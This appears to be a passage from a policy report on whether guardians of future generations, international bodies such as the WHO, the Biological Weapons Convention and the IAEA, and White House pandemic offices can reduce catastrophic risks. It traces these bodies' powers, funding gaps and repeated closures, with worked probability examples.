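The Knesset member's complaint can be made against any guardian. Future people did not choose the guardian and cannot dismiss one who represents them badly. Nobody knows in detail what they will want, so guardians tend to rely on their own opinions. Walker's priorities for 2025–26 included wider payment of a voluntary living wage, a law making culture a statutory duty and a community right to buy buildings. Someone could care a great deal about the people of 2100 and still oppose all three. The Caerphilly Observer reported that Mick Antoniw, a former law officer of the Welsh Government, told the inquiry that the term "future generations" might itself be nebulous.

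Defenders answer that an elected parliament created the post and can abolish it, and that politicians remain free to reject a guardian's advice, as they can reject a scientific adviser's. This argument is strong for Wales, where the commissioner mostly persuades. In October 2026, for example, before an announcement on the M4 motorway, Walker urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards", but the decision was theirs (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). The argument is weaker for the Israeli commission, which could delay the work of elected members.

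Another defence is that future people cannot vote on decisions that will affect them. This is a good reason to represent them, but it does not settle who should do so or how much power that person should have. A guardian who dealt only with catastrophic risks would be more legitimate than one with seven broad goals, because future people will disagree about wages and culture, but very few of them would have wanted a nuclear war or a severe pandemic. The narrower mandate would also make the guardian more useful for reducing catastrophic risk, but it would lose the wide coalition of charities and public bodies that now supports the Welsh post.

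The cases also suggest that guardians with strong powers are less likely to last, though there are too few cases to establish this. Israel closed its guardian's post, which had strong powers, after five years, while the Welsh post has weak powers and has lasted for more than ten. Hungary fits the pattern less well, because its ombudsman had strong powers but lost independence in a general reorganisation.

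The legal challenges proposed for Wales would give the commissioner a power between advice and a veto, since the commissioner could bring a case but a judge would decide it under a law that the Senedd had passed. That power might be limited. The legal scholar Caer Smyth told the inquiry that the duties most open to challenge in court are about procedure. A judge might therefore rule that a health board had failed to consider its long-term needs, but could not tell it how many masks to buy.

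## The case for international bodies

Each office described so far serves a single country, but some dangers start abroad. A new virus may first infect people in a place with few laboratories, or escape from a foreign research institute, and reach every continent before anyone identifies it. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, made this argument to negotiators in November 2026, telling them that a pathogen threat in one place can become a threat everywhere.

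Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because everyone's safety depends mostly on the least prepared countries. In an invented example, 170 well-equipped countries each have a 0.01 per cent chance a year of letting a catastrophic outbreak escape, and 20 poorly equipped countries each have a 1 per cent chance. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one country fails is

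1 − (0.9999¹⁷⁰ × 0.99²⁰)

or about 19.6 per cent. If the 170 countries made themselves perfectly safe, it would fall only to 18.2 per cent. If they helped the other 20 to halve their risk, it would fall to 11.1 per cent. A national office has little reason to spend its budget abroad, so advocates want an international body to do it.

Smallpox eradication is the best evidence for this view. Many rich countries had eliminated the disease by the 1950s but kept vaccinating because a traveller could bring it back. The WHO began an intensified campaign in 1967, and after the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977, every country could stop vaccinating. National health workers gave most of the vaccinations, but no single government could have organised the campaign.

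Asteroids are again an exception, because one country could protect everyone.

### Which risks have a treaty or an agency

*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) maps the international arrangements for each major hazard as they stood in about 2019. It finds no central body with the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate the response to them.

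| Hazard | Main agreement | Main bodies | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Non-Proliferation Treaty | International Atomic Energy Agency, UN Security Council | No enforcement of disarmament; little planning for the aftermath |
| Biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention | A very small support unit | No inspections |
| Pandemics | International Health Regulations | WHO | Weak national capacities; no enforcement |
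| Climate change | UN climate convention, Paris Agreement | The convention's own institutions | No plan for extreme warming or sudden tipping points |
| Asteroids | None specific | Two expert networks linked to the UN | Little planning for an impact |
| Supervolcanoes | None | Scientific associations | No body with a mandate; patchy monitoring |
| Solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth) | None specific | None | Almost no binding rules |

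They also found no treaty on advanced AI, on which international work has begun since.

The amount of international organisation bears little relation to the size of the risk. Supereruptions are far more frequent than globally catastrophic asteroid impacts. Yet Rhodes and Kemp found that asteroids have a warning network and a group of space agencies that plans missions, while volcanoes do not have a standard international scale of alert levels. Astronomers share their data openly, but contributors to the global database on volcanic unrest can hold back new data for two years. The gap exists partly because nobody can stop an eruption, but early warning and stored food would still save lives.

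Some treaties and international bodies deal with a hazard but do not cover its most dangerous part. Climate agreements focus on average warming and have no procedure for responding rapidly if, for example, an ice sheet began to collapse. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction works mainly on natural hazards of ordinary size.

Nuclear arms control has weakened since Rhodes and Kemp drew their map. Sundaram and Mani note that Russia and the United States, which own well over 90 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons, have left many of their agreements with each other. New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, expired in February 2026.

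### How the WHO handles an outbreak

The International Health Regulations bind 196 states, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). A government that learns of a possible emergency has 48 hours to assess it. The government must then notify WHO within 24 hours if the event meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. WHO can also learn of an outbreak from news reports and ask the government to confirm it, but cannot send investigators without its permission.

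The Director-General then consults a committee of outside experts and decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern. A declaration allows the WHO to recommend measures such as screening travellers. Sundaram and Mani stress that governments have no legal duty to follow these recommendations. They also cite criticism that the system was too "all or nothing", with no level between an emergency and normal conditions.

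The WHO declared an emergency over Covid-19 on 30 January 2020, when it knew of fewer than 100 cases outside China. Many governments took few measures until March. An earlier alarm might have helped, but most governments did not use the weeks of warning they had.

Member states agreed to amend the Regulations in June 2024. The amendments add a higher level of alarm, a "pandemic emergency", for the most serious threats. They also create a mechanism to coordinate funding and a committee that helps states carry out the rules but cannot punish anyone. The South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries, observes that the amendments give the WHO no new powers and that the real challenge is putting them into practice.

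Amendments to the Regulations automatically bind every state that does not object in time. According to a ministerial answer to the UK Parliament, states had ten months, until 19 July 2025, to reject the 2024 amendments or enter reservations. Britain accepted them all. New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025) reports that the United States sent its rejection on 18 July. The amendments came into force for most other members in September 2025, 15 months after their adoption.

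### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The Pandemic Agreement will bind only states that ratify it. The World Health Assembly, in which all the WHO's members vote, adopted it on 20 May 2025. In committee the day before, 124 countries voted for it and none against, with 11 abstentions.

Countries that join will have to plan how to prevent pandemics, watch for diseases that pass from animals to people, train health workers and help spread vaccine production across more regions. Many of these duties are loosely worded and let each government decide what is appropriate under its own laws. The text also denies the WHO any power to impose lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination.

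The most specific promise is that, in a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, drugs and tests they are producing, at least half of it as a donation. If they made 8 billion vaccine doses in a year, the WHO would receive 1.6 billion, enough to give two doses to about a tenth of the world's population. During Covid-19, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received any dose by the end of 2021.

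In return, countries would quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, which scientists need to design vaccines and tests. But Rhodes and Kemp describe how the exchange of influenza samples broke down in 2006 and 2007, after Indonesia objected that foreign companies were using its samples to make vaccines it could not afford. The WHO's members later agreed on a framework under which countries provide samples in exchange for a share of products, but it covers only pandemic influenza.

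Negotiators have been unable since July 2025 to agree on the annex that is supposed to settle the details of the wider exchange. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that developing countries want manufacturers to sign binding contracts. The Africa Group goes further and wants samples and data to stay under the control of the country or region they came from. A company would need an access agreement with that country or region and a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO.

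Some negotiators reply that companies can get genetic sequences elsewhere. Pakistan, speaking for its region, answered that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access. Strict conditions could delay access by days at the start of a pandemic, when speed matters most, but countries that expect nothing in return may stop sharing. Contracts signed in advance would avoid most of the delay.

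*As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the European Union's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, blames ideological polarisation and warns that it could derail the Agreement. The remaining disputes are also technical. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates at the September round discussed which pathogens count as having pandemic potential, which laboratories and databases would take part, and to whom an advisory group would report. They found the atmosphere calm but reached no consensus.

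No country can sign or ratify the Agreement until member states finish the annex, as the WHO (2026) confirmed in May, when it was clear that they would miss their first deadline. The new deadline is the Assembly of May 2027, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) repeats that aim. So as of December 2026, the Agreement has none of the 60 ratifications it needs to enter into force.

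### The WHO without the United States

On his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. He accused the organisation of mishandling Covid-19, failing to reform and charging his country too much. The United States had been the largest donor, giving about $1.3 billion across 2022 and 2023. It left owing about $260 million in dues.

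The remaining members approved $4.2 billion for all the WHO's work in 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than the $5.3 billion first proposed. They also agreed to raise their dues by 20 per cent. This will help more than an equal rise in voluntary gifts would, because donors attach conditions to most gifts, while the WHO can spend dues where they are needed. Even so, the organisation planned to lose about a quarter of its staff by mid-2026.

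Poorer countries are also short of money to prepare for pandemics. In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated that these countries needed about $10 billion a year in extra international funding. The Pandemic Fund, which opened that year to help fill the gap, has raised only a few billion dollars in total.

The United States no longer pays for the WHO's work, but it will still benefit if the WHO stops an outbreak abroad. This is the free-riding expected with a public good. The United States still pursues foreign disease surveillance, and has sought access to disease samples through health agreements negotiated with individual African governments. Such deals may protect Americans fairly well, but they weaken the position of countries that want to exchange samples for vaccines through a common system.

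### Inspectors for nuclear material but not for germs

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no organisation to check that states comply. Rhodes and Kemp found that its support unit had three people, and member states agreed in 2022 to add a fourth. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that the Convention's yearly budget of $1.4 million was smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

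| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention | 4 | About $1.4 million for the whole Convention, around 2020 | No |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | About 500 | About €70 million, around 2019 | Yes |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | About 2,500 | More than €400 million | Yes |

Large violations of a treaty can go undetected when it has no inspectors, as with the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union was one of the Convention's original backers, and for years afterwards it secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

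A state that suspects another of violating the Convention can call a consultation and then complain to the Security Council. Russia did both in 2022, accusing Ukraine and the United States. Its complaint was the first formal one the Council had received under the Convention. The consultation ended without consensus, and the Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation, largely for lack of evidence, according to Sundaram and Mani. Good evidence might not have changed the outcome, because the United States could have vetoed the proposal.

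The IAEA's inspectors have a clearer task, which is to detect in time whether a state has diverted enough nuclear material for one bomb. The agency sets that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Most states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the agency, and inspectors then measure it, seal containers and install cameras. For material that a state could quickly put into a weapon, they aim to detect a loss within about a month. This work takes more than a third of the agency's regular budget, and the rest supports tasks such as nuclear safety and medicine.

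Before 1991 the inspectors missed a secret nuclear programme in Iraq because they mostly checked what Iraq had declared. States can now sign an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and test dust for traces of nuclear material. The agency's governing board can report a violation to the Security Council but cannot punish it. The board reported North Korea in 1993, and North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006.

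President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Alliances and the high cost of a bomb explain part of the difference. Inspections probably helped too, since a government is more likely to give up the option of building a bomb if it can see that its neighbours have done the same.

A larger budget alone would not give the Biological Weapons Convention an inspection system like the one for nuclear material. Plutonium is scarce and inspectors can weigh it, but a laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample, using equipment that also makes medicines. Negotiators tried to agree on inspections until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft agreement. It argued that inspectors would not catch countries that cheated but might expose companies' secrets.

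That is a serious objection to copying the IAEA, but a much weaker one to a larger support unit. Rhodes and Kemp note that the Convention has extremely limited capacity even to follow new developments in biology. A dozen scientists could do that work without inspecting any factories.

### The European Union's health emergency authority

A smaller group of countries can pool money more easily than the whole world can. In September 2021 the European Commission, the European Union's executive, set up the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA) as one of its departments, with about €6 billion for 2022 to 2027. HERA identifies threats, pays for research, and buys and stockpiles medical countermeasures for the member states, much as BARDA does in the United States.

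HERA's first test came in 2022, when mpox, a disease related to smallpox, began to spread in Europe. HERA ordered about 109,000 doses of vaccine in June, and the first arrived that month. The following year it signed contracts, costing about €160 million a year, that reserve factory space for up to 325 million vaccine doses a year in a future emergency. That is roughly 50 cents for each dose of capacity. The reserved capacity fills one of the gaps Britain left when it closed its Vaccine Taskforce, but nobody will know how quickly the factories can deliver until there is a pandemic.

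The European Court of Auditors examined the EU's Covid-19 vaccine purchases in 2022. It found that the Commission started late but eventually secured enough vaccines of several types, though it had little power to make companies deliver on time. The Commission had also created HERA before properly studying what it could learn from its own purchasing. In 2024 the auditors found that HERA's duties partly overlap with those of the EU's medical agencies. These audits mainly covered the purchases of 2020 and 2021 and the older agencies, so they are better evidence of the problems HERA inherited than of its own performance.

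### Proposals for the United Nations

HERA deals only with health. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), which the Finnish foreign ministry funded, suggested a United Nations office for all existential risks. The office would support research, pass the findings to the UN bodies that deal with risky activities, and alert the whole UN system if a new danger appeared. It could begin as a team inside the UN's disaster reduction or humanitarian office and separate later.

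The proposal discusses its own weaknesses. Like a central office in one country, an international body might lead other agencies to neglect extreme risks. It would need steady funding and probably a country to champion it, and agencies might quarrel over their responsibilities. The Global Priorities Project also concedes that each of its ideas for raising international attention might succeed without producing any tangible result.

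An envoy or commissioner for future generations is an older idea. Rhodes and Kemp report that supporters failed to get an ombudsman at the Rio+20 summit in 2012, and that a report from the UN Secretary-General the following year was not binding. The Global Priorities Project adds that a commissioner might overlap with existing UN agencies and focus mostly on pollution or cultural heritage.

Secretary-General António Guterres revived the subject in 2021 by proposing a special envoy for future generations and an emergency platform, a procedure for bringing governments, UN agencies, banks and companies together in a worldwide crisis. The platform would start when a shock was large enough and stop when the crisis ended, so it would not be a permanent organisation. During Covid-19, for example, it might have dealt with vaccines, closed borders and debt together, instead of leaving each to a different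 body.

UN member states adopted the Pact for the Future and a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. The Pact opens with a warning about "rising catastrophic and existential risks", but member states did not set up an office to address them. On the emergency platform, they asked the Secretary-General to keep developing, in consultation with them, ways to respond to "complex global shocks". The declaration took note of his plan for an envoy but did not create the post. Governments will review progress in 2028.

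An emergency platform would have had no power over any government, but some states still feared that it would let the Secretary-General interfere in their affairs. Its failure to win full approval suggests that an office with power over governments has very little chance at present.

### Whether a body that cannot compel states is worth having

Critics object that all these bodies depend on the consent of states. A state can refuse to ratify the Pandemic Agreement, expel nuclear inspectors or leave the WHO, and the states most likely to do so may be the ones whose cooperation matters most.

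The Global Priorities Project accepts that all international agreements are voluntary, but cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as evidence that they can still work. The treaty came into force in 1989, a few years after scientists discovered the damage. No central authority enforces the rules, but nearly every state has joined, and the ozone layer should recover by about the middle of this century.

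The example is encouraging, but the problem was unusually easy to solve. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and substitutes soon became affordable. The treaty also relied more on incentives than on goodwill. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and a fund paid poorer members to switch.

The negotiators of the pandemic annex could use the same approach. Countries that share samples would get vaccines, and manufacturers would get samples by signing contracts. The contracts could be enforceable even if the treaty is not, because a company is easier to take to court than a government. This would not stop a rich country from banning vaccine exports in a crisis, so more regions would still need factories.

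An international body without an army can also use inspections to give governments the information they need to act. The IAEA could not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, but its inspectors found discrepancies in the country's plutonium declarations in 1992, 14 years before the first nuclear test.

Neither answer works well against the most powerful states. The Security Council is supposed to enforce the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its five permanent members are the five countries the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, and each has a veto. Sundaram and Mani note that the Council has never used its powers to enforce those countries' promise to disarm. If Russia or the United States builds up its arsenal now that New START has expired, no international body can make it stop.

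## The case that such units are too fragile: White House pandemic offices

Every arrangement described so far works only if the unit still exists when the catastrophe comes, and sceptics doubt that it will. If a severe pandemic has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, a unit that lasts four years has only a 7.8 per cent chance (1 − 0.98⁴) of facing one. The government will most likely open the unit, pay for it and close it without needing it. Sceptics believe that politicians gain from opening such units and lose almost nothing by closing them. If that is true, it hardly matters where the units are put.

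The White House is a good place to test this view, because presidents have been opening and closing pandemic offices there since 1998.

### What voters reward

Much of the sceptical case rests on how people vote. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied about 3,100 American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they added up two kinds of federal spending in the three years before an election: relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning. They then tested whether the president's party did better where spending had risen, controlling for disaster damage, the party's previous vote, lasting differences between counties and national swings.

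Relief won votes. Their model uses the logarithm of spending per person plus one dollar, so when relief rises from $1 to $10 a head, the president's party gains

0.454 × ln(11 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.77

percentage points in that county. This works out at about $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, although it did far more good. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. On these figures, a president with $27 million to spend could win about 1,000 votes with relief, or prevent about $400 million of damage and win none.

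Federal spending followed the same pattern as the votes. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

The study is limited as evidence about pandemic offices because it covers storms, floods, fires and earthquakes, and measures grants and projects, not offices. The $15 is an average, and Healy and Malhotra accept that the best project the government has not yet funded might do somewhat less good than that. They also found that voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but not relief that helped a whole community, such as money to clear debris. So voters may like receiving money and have no particular objection to preparation. Either way, a White House office would do badly with voters, because it does not give money to individuals.

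The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises some contrary evidence, a 2022 study in which Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found that voters care more about preparedness than legislators assume. If they are right, politicians who neglect preparation are misjudging the public, and better information might change their behaviour. But people who tell researchers they care about preparedness may not change their vote over it.

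### Whether an office can take the place of capacity

Sceptics also suspect that an office can be a cheap substitute for real preparation. After a frightening outbreak, a president wants to act quickly and can announce a small coordinating office at once, whereas laboratories, factories and stockpiles cost billions and take years.

The pandemic office that Congress created in 2022 is limited to 25 employees, while the health department's preparedness agency had $3.6 billion and the equivalent of 1,270 full-time staff in 2024, according to ASPR's *FY 2025 President's Request*. If we assume that each of the office's 25 employees costs $300,000 a year, the office would cost $7.5 million a year, or about 0.2 per cent of the agency's budget.

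It is harder to show that the office replaced other preparedness spending. The agency's budget was the same in 2023 and 2024, while the White House was setting up the office, which fits the sceptics' suspicion. But President Biden also asked for another $10.5 billion for the agency, and Congress did not provide it. It seems more likely that he wanted both the office and the extra money, and could get only the office, which was cheaper. To prove their claim, sceptics would have to show that the government would have bought more masks or vaccines without the office, and nobody seems to have done so.

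### Opened after outbreaks, closed by new presidents

Most of these offices belonged to the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign policy and defence. The council's sections are called directorates. Roll Call's *White House preparedness for pandemic threat has faltered across four presidencies* (2020) traces the offices' history up to Covid-19.

| When | President | What happened | Circumstances |
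|---|---|---|---|
| From 1998 | Clinton | The council gains a health and security office | No single outbreak |
| 2001 | Bush | The office closes | New president |
| After the anthrax attacks of 2001 | Bush | The office reopens | Anthrax sent by post |
| 2009 | Obama | The office closes and three directorates share its work | New president |
| 2016 | Obama | A Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense opens | Ebola in West Africa |
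| May 2018 | Trump | The directorate closes and other units absorb its work | New national security adviser |
| By 2023 | Biden | The directorate exists again | Covid-19 |
| July 2023 | Biden | The office created by Congress opens | Covid-19 |
| By the end of June 2025 | Trump | The last staff of that office leave | New president |
| July 2026 | Trump | The office gets a director | Ebola in Congo and other outbreaks |

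All four closures came under a president who had taken over from the other party. The reopenings all followed a disease outbreak or a biological attack, though not every outbreak led to one. Obama closed the office in 2009, the year an influenza pandemic began, and did not reopen it until after Ebola. In 2020, after criticism of the 2018 closure, officials discussed another pandemic office, in the State Department, according to The Hill's *Trump administration planning pandemic office at the State Department*.

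Sceptics would predict this pattern, but voters may not be the main reason for it. New presidents reorganise their staff, and an office associated with the last president is easy to cut. Kenneth Bernard, the doctor and retired rear admiral who led the first office under Clinton and came back to reopen it under Bush, told Roll Call that people throughout the national security system would rather leave public health out. They train for conflict with states such as Russia and China, and regard disease as someone else's work. If Bernard is right, even voters who cared about preparedness would have trouble keeping such an office open.

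Closing an office can also hurt a president politically. The closure did Trump little political harm in 2018, but by October 2020 it was a campaign issue, and CNN (2020) was fact-checking it for voters. The risk to a president is usually small, because a pandemic is unlikely to arrive before the next election.

### Abolished or merged: the dispute over 2018

In spring 2018 John Bolton, Trump's new national security adviser, reorganised the council's staff. The administration dismissed Rear Admiral Tim Ziemer, the head of the global health directorate, on 9 May, the day after the Democratic Republic of the Congo confirmed an Ebola outbreak. CSIS's *Health Security Downgraded at the White House* reports that the administration also abolished his post. The Simons Center's *Global health security team disbanded* quotes a spokesman as saying that the council "remains committed to global health,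 global health security and biodefense".

Two people who ran the work, one before Ziemer and one after the reorganisation, disagree about what happened. Beth Cameron, the directorate's first head, wrote in The Washington Post (*I ran the White House pandemic office. Trump closed it*, 2020) that the White House had dissolved her old office, which she compared to a smoke alarm, and left the country less prepared. She argued that nobody in the White House was clearly leading the response when the coronavirus appeared, and that the country lost valuable time. Her office, she said, would have pushed agencies to fix the shortages of tests and protective equipment.

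Morrison (2020), in *No, the White House didn't 'dissolve' its pandemic response office*, replied three days later that the administration had merged three overlapping directorates, which dealt with arms control, terrorism using weapons of mass destruction, and global health. He thought the new unit was stronger because experts in related fields worked together. Its staff drafted the National Biodefense Strategy of 2018 and coordinated American help against Ebola in Congo. He also gave the council's size as a reason for the merger. The council's staff had grown to nearly 400, about four times its size under Clinton, and people in both parties thought it too large.

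Both accounts are largely accurate, because Cameron is describing the office and Morrison its staff and tasks. Most of the experts stayed. Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *NSC Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense Dissolved* notes that some joined a unit on weapons of mass destruction and others a unit on international organisations. But the White House lost a senior official who worked only on disease. CNN reported that the next official with similar duties had less authority than Ziemer. Jeremy Konyndyk, who led the American aid agency's response to Ebola under Obama, argued in Just Security that the remaining experts were highly capable but had little access to decision-makers.

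Whether this mattered depends on who else could get the president's attention. Under the 2018 strategy, the health secretary, Alex Azar, was in charge of coordinating biodefence across the government. Bernard thought this unrealistic and doubted that a defence secretary would return a health secretary's calls. His view gets some support from Crimson Contagion, a 2019 exercise in which the health department and a dozen states rehearsed an influenza pandemic that began in China. They foresaw states fighting over scarce equipment and federal agencies unsure who was in charge. Both problems appeared in 2020, and the lessons of the exercise do not seem to have reached the top of the administration.

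According to Roll Call, it is unclear whether a dedicated directorate would have done better. The exercise also slightly supports Morrison's argument, since it shows that serious preparation continued after the directorate was gone. The government knew about the problems in 2019. A directorate could have repeated the warning at a higher level, but the president would still have had to act on it.

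### The office that Congress created

Congress tried to break the cycle by law. On 29 December 2022 it created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices that serve the president directly. Almost seven months later, the White House opened what MeriTalk called a "permanent office" and gave it the duties of the existing Covid-19 and mpox teams. Its first director was Paul Friedrichs, a retired major general who had been running the revived National Security Council directorate, according to AABB (2023).

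The director has a strong position on paper. The statute *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* in the U.S. Code makes the director the president's principal adviser on pandemics and a member of the National Security Council. The director gives departments strategic direction, oversees exercises and leads the government's work on medical countermeasures jointly with the health secretary. The office must also make sure, as far as feasible, that the government acts on the lessons of past exercises and outbreaks. That duty seems designed to prevent a repeat of the government's failure to act on the lessons of the Crimson Contagion exercise.

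The law's details are weaker. Other agencies may give the director information, but the law does not require them to, and the director can borrow their staff only if they agree. The law caps the office at 25 employees but sets no minimum, gives the director no fixed term, and sets no deadline for filling a vacancy in the post. It also specifies no amount of funding, and no published budget for the office is known. When Biden transferred the Covid-19 coordinator's duties to the office by executive order in April 2024, his budget director estimated that the order would not affect federal costs (Young 2024, *Budgetary Impact Analysis for Executive Order on COVID-19 and Public Health Preparedness*).

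Sources differ on the office's peak size. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* puts it at 15 employees in 2024. Nikki Romanik, who led the office with Friedrichs, writes in Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* that it had more than 20 experts. She may be including people on loan from other agencies.

Romanik credits the office with leading the domestic response to bird flu, Marburg virus and clade I mpox, a more dangerous form of mpox than the one that spread to many countries in 2022. The office also worked to replenish the national stockpile, mapped what the government was spending on medical countermeasures, and set up an alliance with other countries to protect supplies of important drugs. The mapping may have been the most useful of these, because a country that does not know which vaccines and drugs it is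 already paying for will leave gaps.

However, she is describing her own work, and most of the results she reports are outputs rather than lives saved. Bird flu had spread through dairy herds in more than a dozen states by the end of 2024, when the office was near full strength. The spread might have been worse without the office, but coordination alone did not stop the virus. Some of the gains were short-lived. Romanik writes that the office helped shift federal research towards threats such as bird flu, yet in May 2025 the health department cancelled BARDA's awards for Moderna's pandemic influenza vaccines.

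Trump's second administration inherited six of the office's staff in January 2025, and all of them had left by the end of June. Accounts differ on whether the office had a director in that period. NOTUS reports that Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, led it until he resigned. Romanik says that Parker ran a separate biosecurity directorate on the National Security Council and that his widely reported appointment to the pandemic office never happened. When Parker left in July 2025, both units were empty.

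The office stayed empty for about a year. In early July 2026, with Ebola spreading fast in Congo, the administration put Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official, in charge of the office. Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola outbreak, returned to the National Security Council. SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026) reports that the office had two employees that month, while NOTUS reports one in the office and Idowu at the council.

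A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that three councils, for national security, homeland security and domestic policy, were handling pandemic preparedness together to cover both global and domestic needs. This resembles Morrison's 2020 argument that the work continues under other names. Shared responsibility can work well, as it does in Finland, but Brenner was on loan from the health department to help with the current outbreaks, and an official in that position has little time to prepare for the next one. Five former health officials told NOTUS that the staffing left the country at risk of being underprepared, though several praised Brenner and Idowu personally.

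One delay suggests that the councils were short of people too. In 2025 Trump ordered new rules on gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful to humans, and set deadlines of up to 180 days. By July 2026 the rules had not appeared. An anonymous former official blamed constant turnover at the National Security Council and the White House science office, which was responsible for the rules. Because the pandemic office was not responsible for them, the delay is evidence of thin staffing in general rather than in that office.

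Even the small revival of July 2026 may be over. On 30 November the administration made Brenner acting head of the FDA (ABC News, *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis*, 2026). Acting heads can usually serve for about seven months. Neither that article nor CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post* mentions a successor at the pandemic office, and no announcement of one is known as of early December.

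The law has remained in force throughout, but it preserved only the office's legal existence, not its staff, knowledge or influence. When the White House wanted a pandemic director again because of Ebola, it could fill the existing post without a reorganisation or a new law.

### Whether any safeguard has worked

Supporters of these offices can accept most of this history and conclude that the next office needs better protection. They usually propose career staff who stay when the government changes, reports to the legislature, fixed terms for directors, and funding that a new government cannot easily cut.

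Experienced officials can carry knowledge from one administration to the next, but only if the new one wants them to stay. Because Cameron was a civil servant, she stayed at the White House for two months after Trump first took office in January 2017. She briefed his national security adviser and handed a working directorate to Ziemer, and it lasted another 14 months. But in 2025, the six remaining staff were gone within about five months.

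Written plans are a weaker substitute. Obama's staff left Trump's first administration a guide to handling outbreaks, but it was shelved, according to the article that SEJ quotes. The pandemic office's guide went to the National Security Council in 2025. One former official told NOTUS that the administration had probably taken it out again, but the official did not know how closely anyone was following it. The campaign group American Oversight (2026) has since requested records to find out which plans are in force.

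A duty to report to Congress can reveal that a working agency is falling behind, as with NASA's search for asteroids, but it cannot keep an agency working. The law requires the pandemic office to report every two years on biological threats and on the government's readiness for them. The first report was due on 29 June 2024 and the second on 29 June 2026, when the office had no staff to write it. Someone else in the White House could have written it, but the law sets no penalty if nobody does.

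The director of the pandemic office never had a fixed term, so that safeguard is untested in the White House. The Welsh commissioner's seven-year term seems to have helped that post survive changes of government. But the Knesset closed the Israeli commissioner's post after one term, so a fixed term may not protect an office even if it protects the person who holds it. It would also suit a presidential adviser badly, because a president who could not dismiss a predecessor's adviser could ignore them.

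Protected funding has the best record, but the evidence comes from Finland's fund for emergency stocks. A similar fund would have paid salaries at the White House pandemic office, but it would not have required the president to hire staff.

A legal minimum number of staff might protect the office better, as the court ruling against FEMA's staff cuts suggests. If the 2022 law had required the pandemic office to have at least ten employees, someone could have sued to enforce that requirement. A judge might still be reluctant to tell a president how to run his own staff, which is a reason to put the most important work outside the White House.

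Healy and Malhotra's results suggest the same. Stockpiles, factories and research contracts have suppliers, workers and local politicians who will complain if the money stops, while few people outside Washington notice when a dozen advisers leave. BARDA, for example, survived the loss of many of its vaccine projects. A new government can redirect an agency like BARDA more easily than it can close it. Where policy is likely to change between governments, this favours putting staff and equipment in large agencies and using a White House office only to coordinate them.

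### What harm the closures did

Nobody can say how many people died because of any of these closures. The case for serious harm is best for 2018, because a pandemic followed within two years, and it depends mainly on speed. If infections double every three days, a delay of one week multiplies them by

2^(7/3) ≈ 5

so even a few days gained at the start could have saved many lives. An office that had raised the alarm in January 2020, and had got agencies to fix the shortage of tests, might have been worth far more than it cost.

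Senior officials were already warning Trump about the virus in late January 2020, and one more warning might not have led to action. Cameron herself wrote that the full impact of the closure was impossible to assess, though she thought it had clearly contributed to the slow response. Her view is plausible for matters such as testing, where a White House official could have pressed the agencies every day, but much less plausible for decisions that the president made himself.

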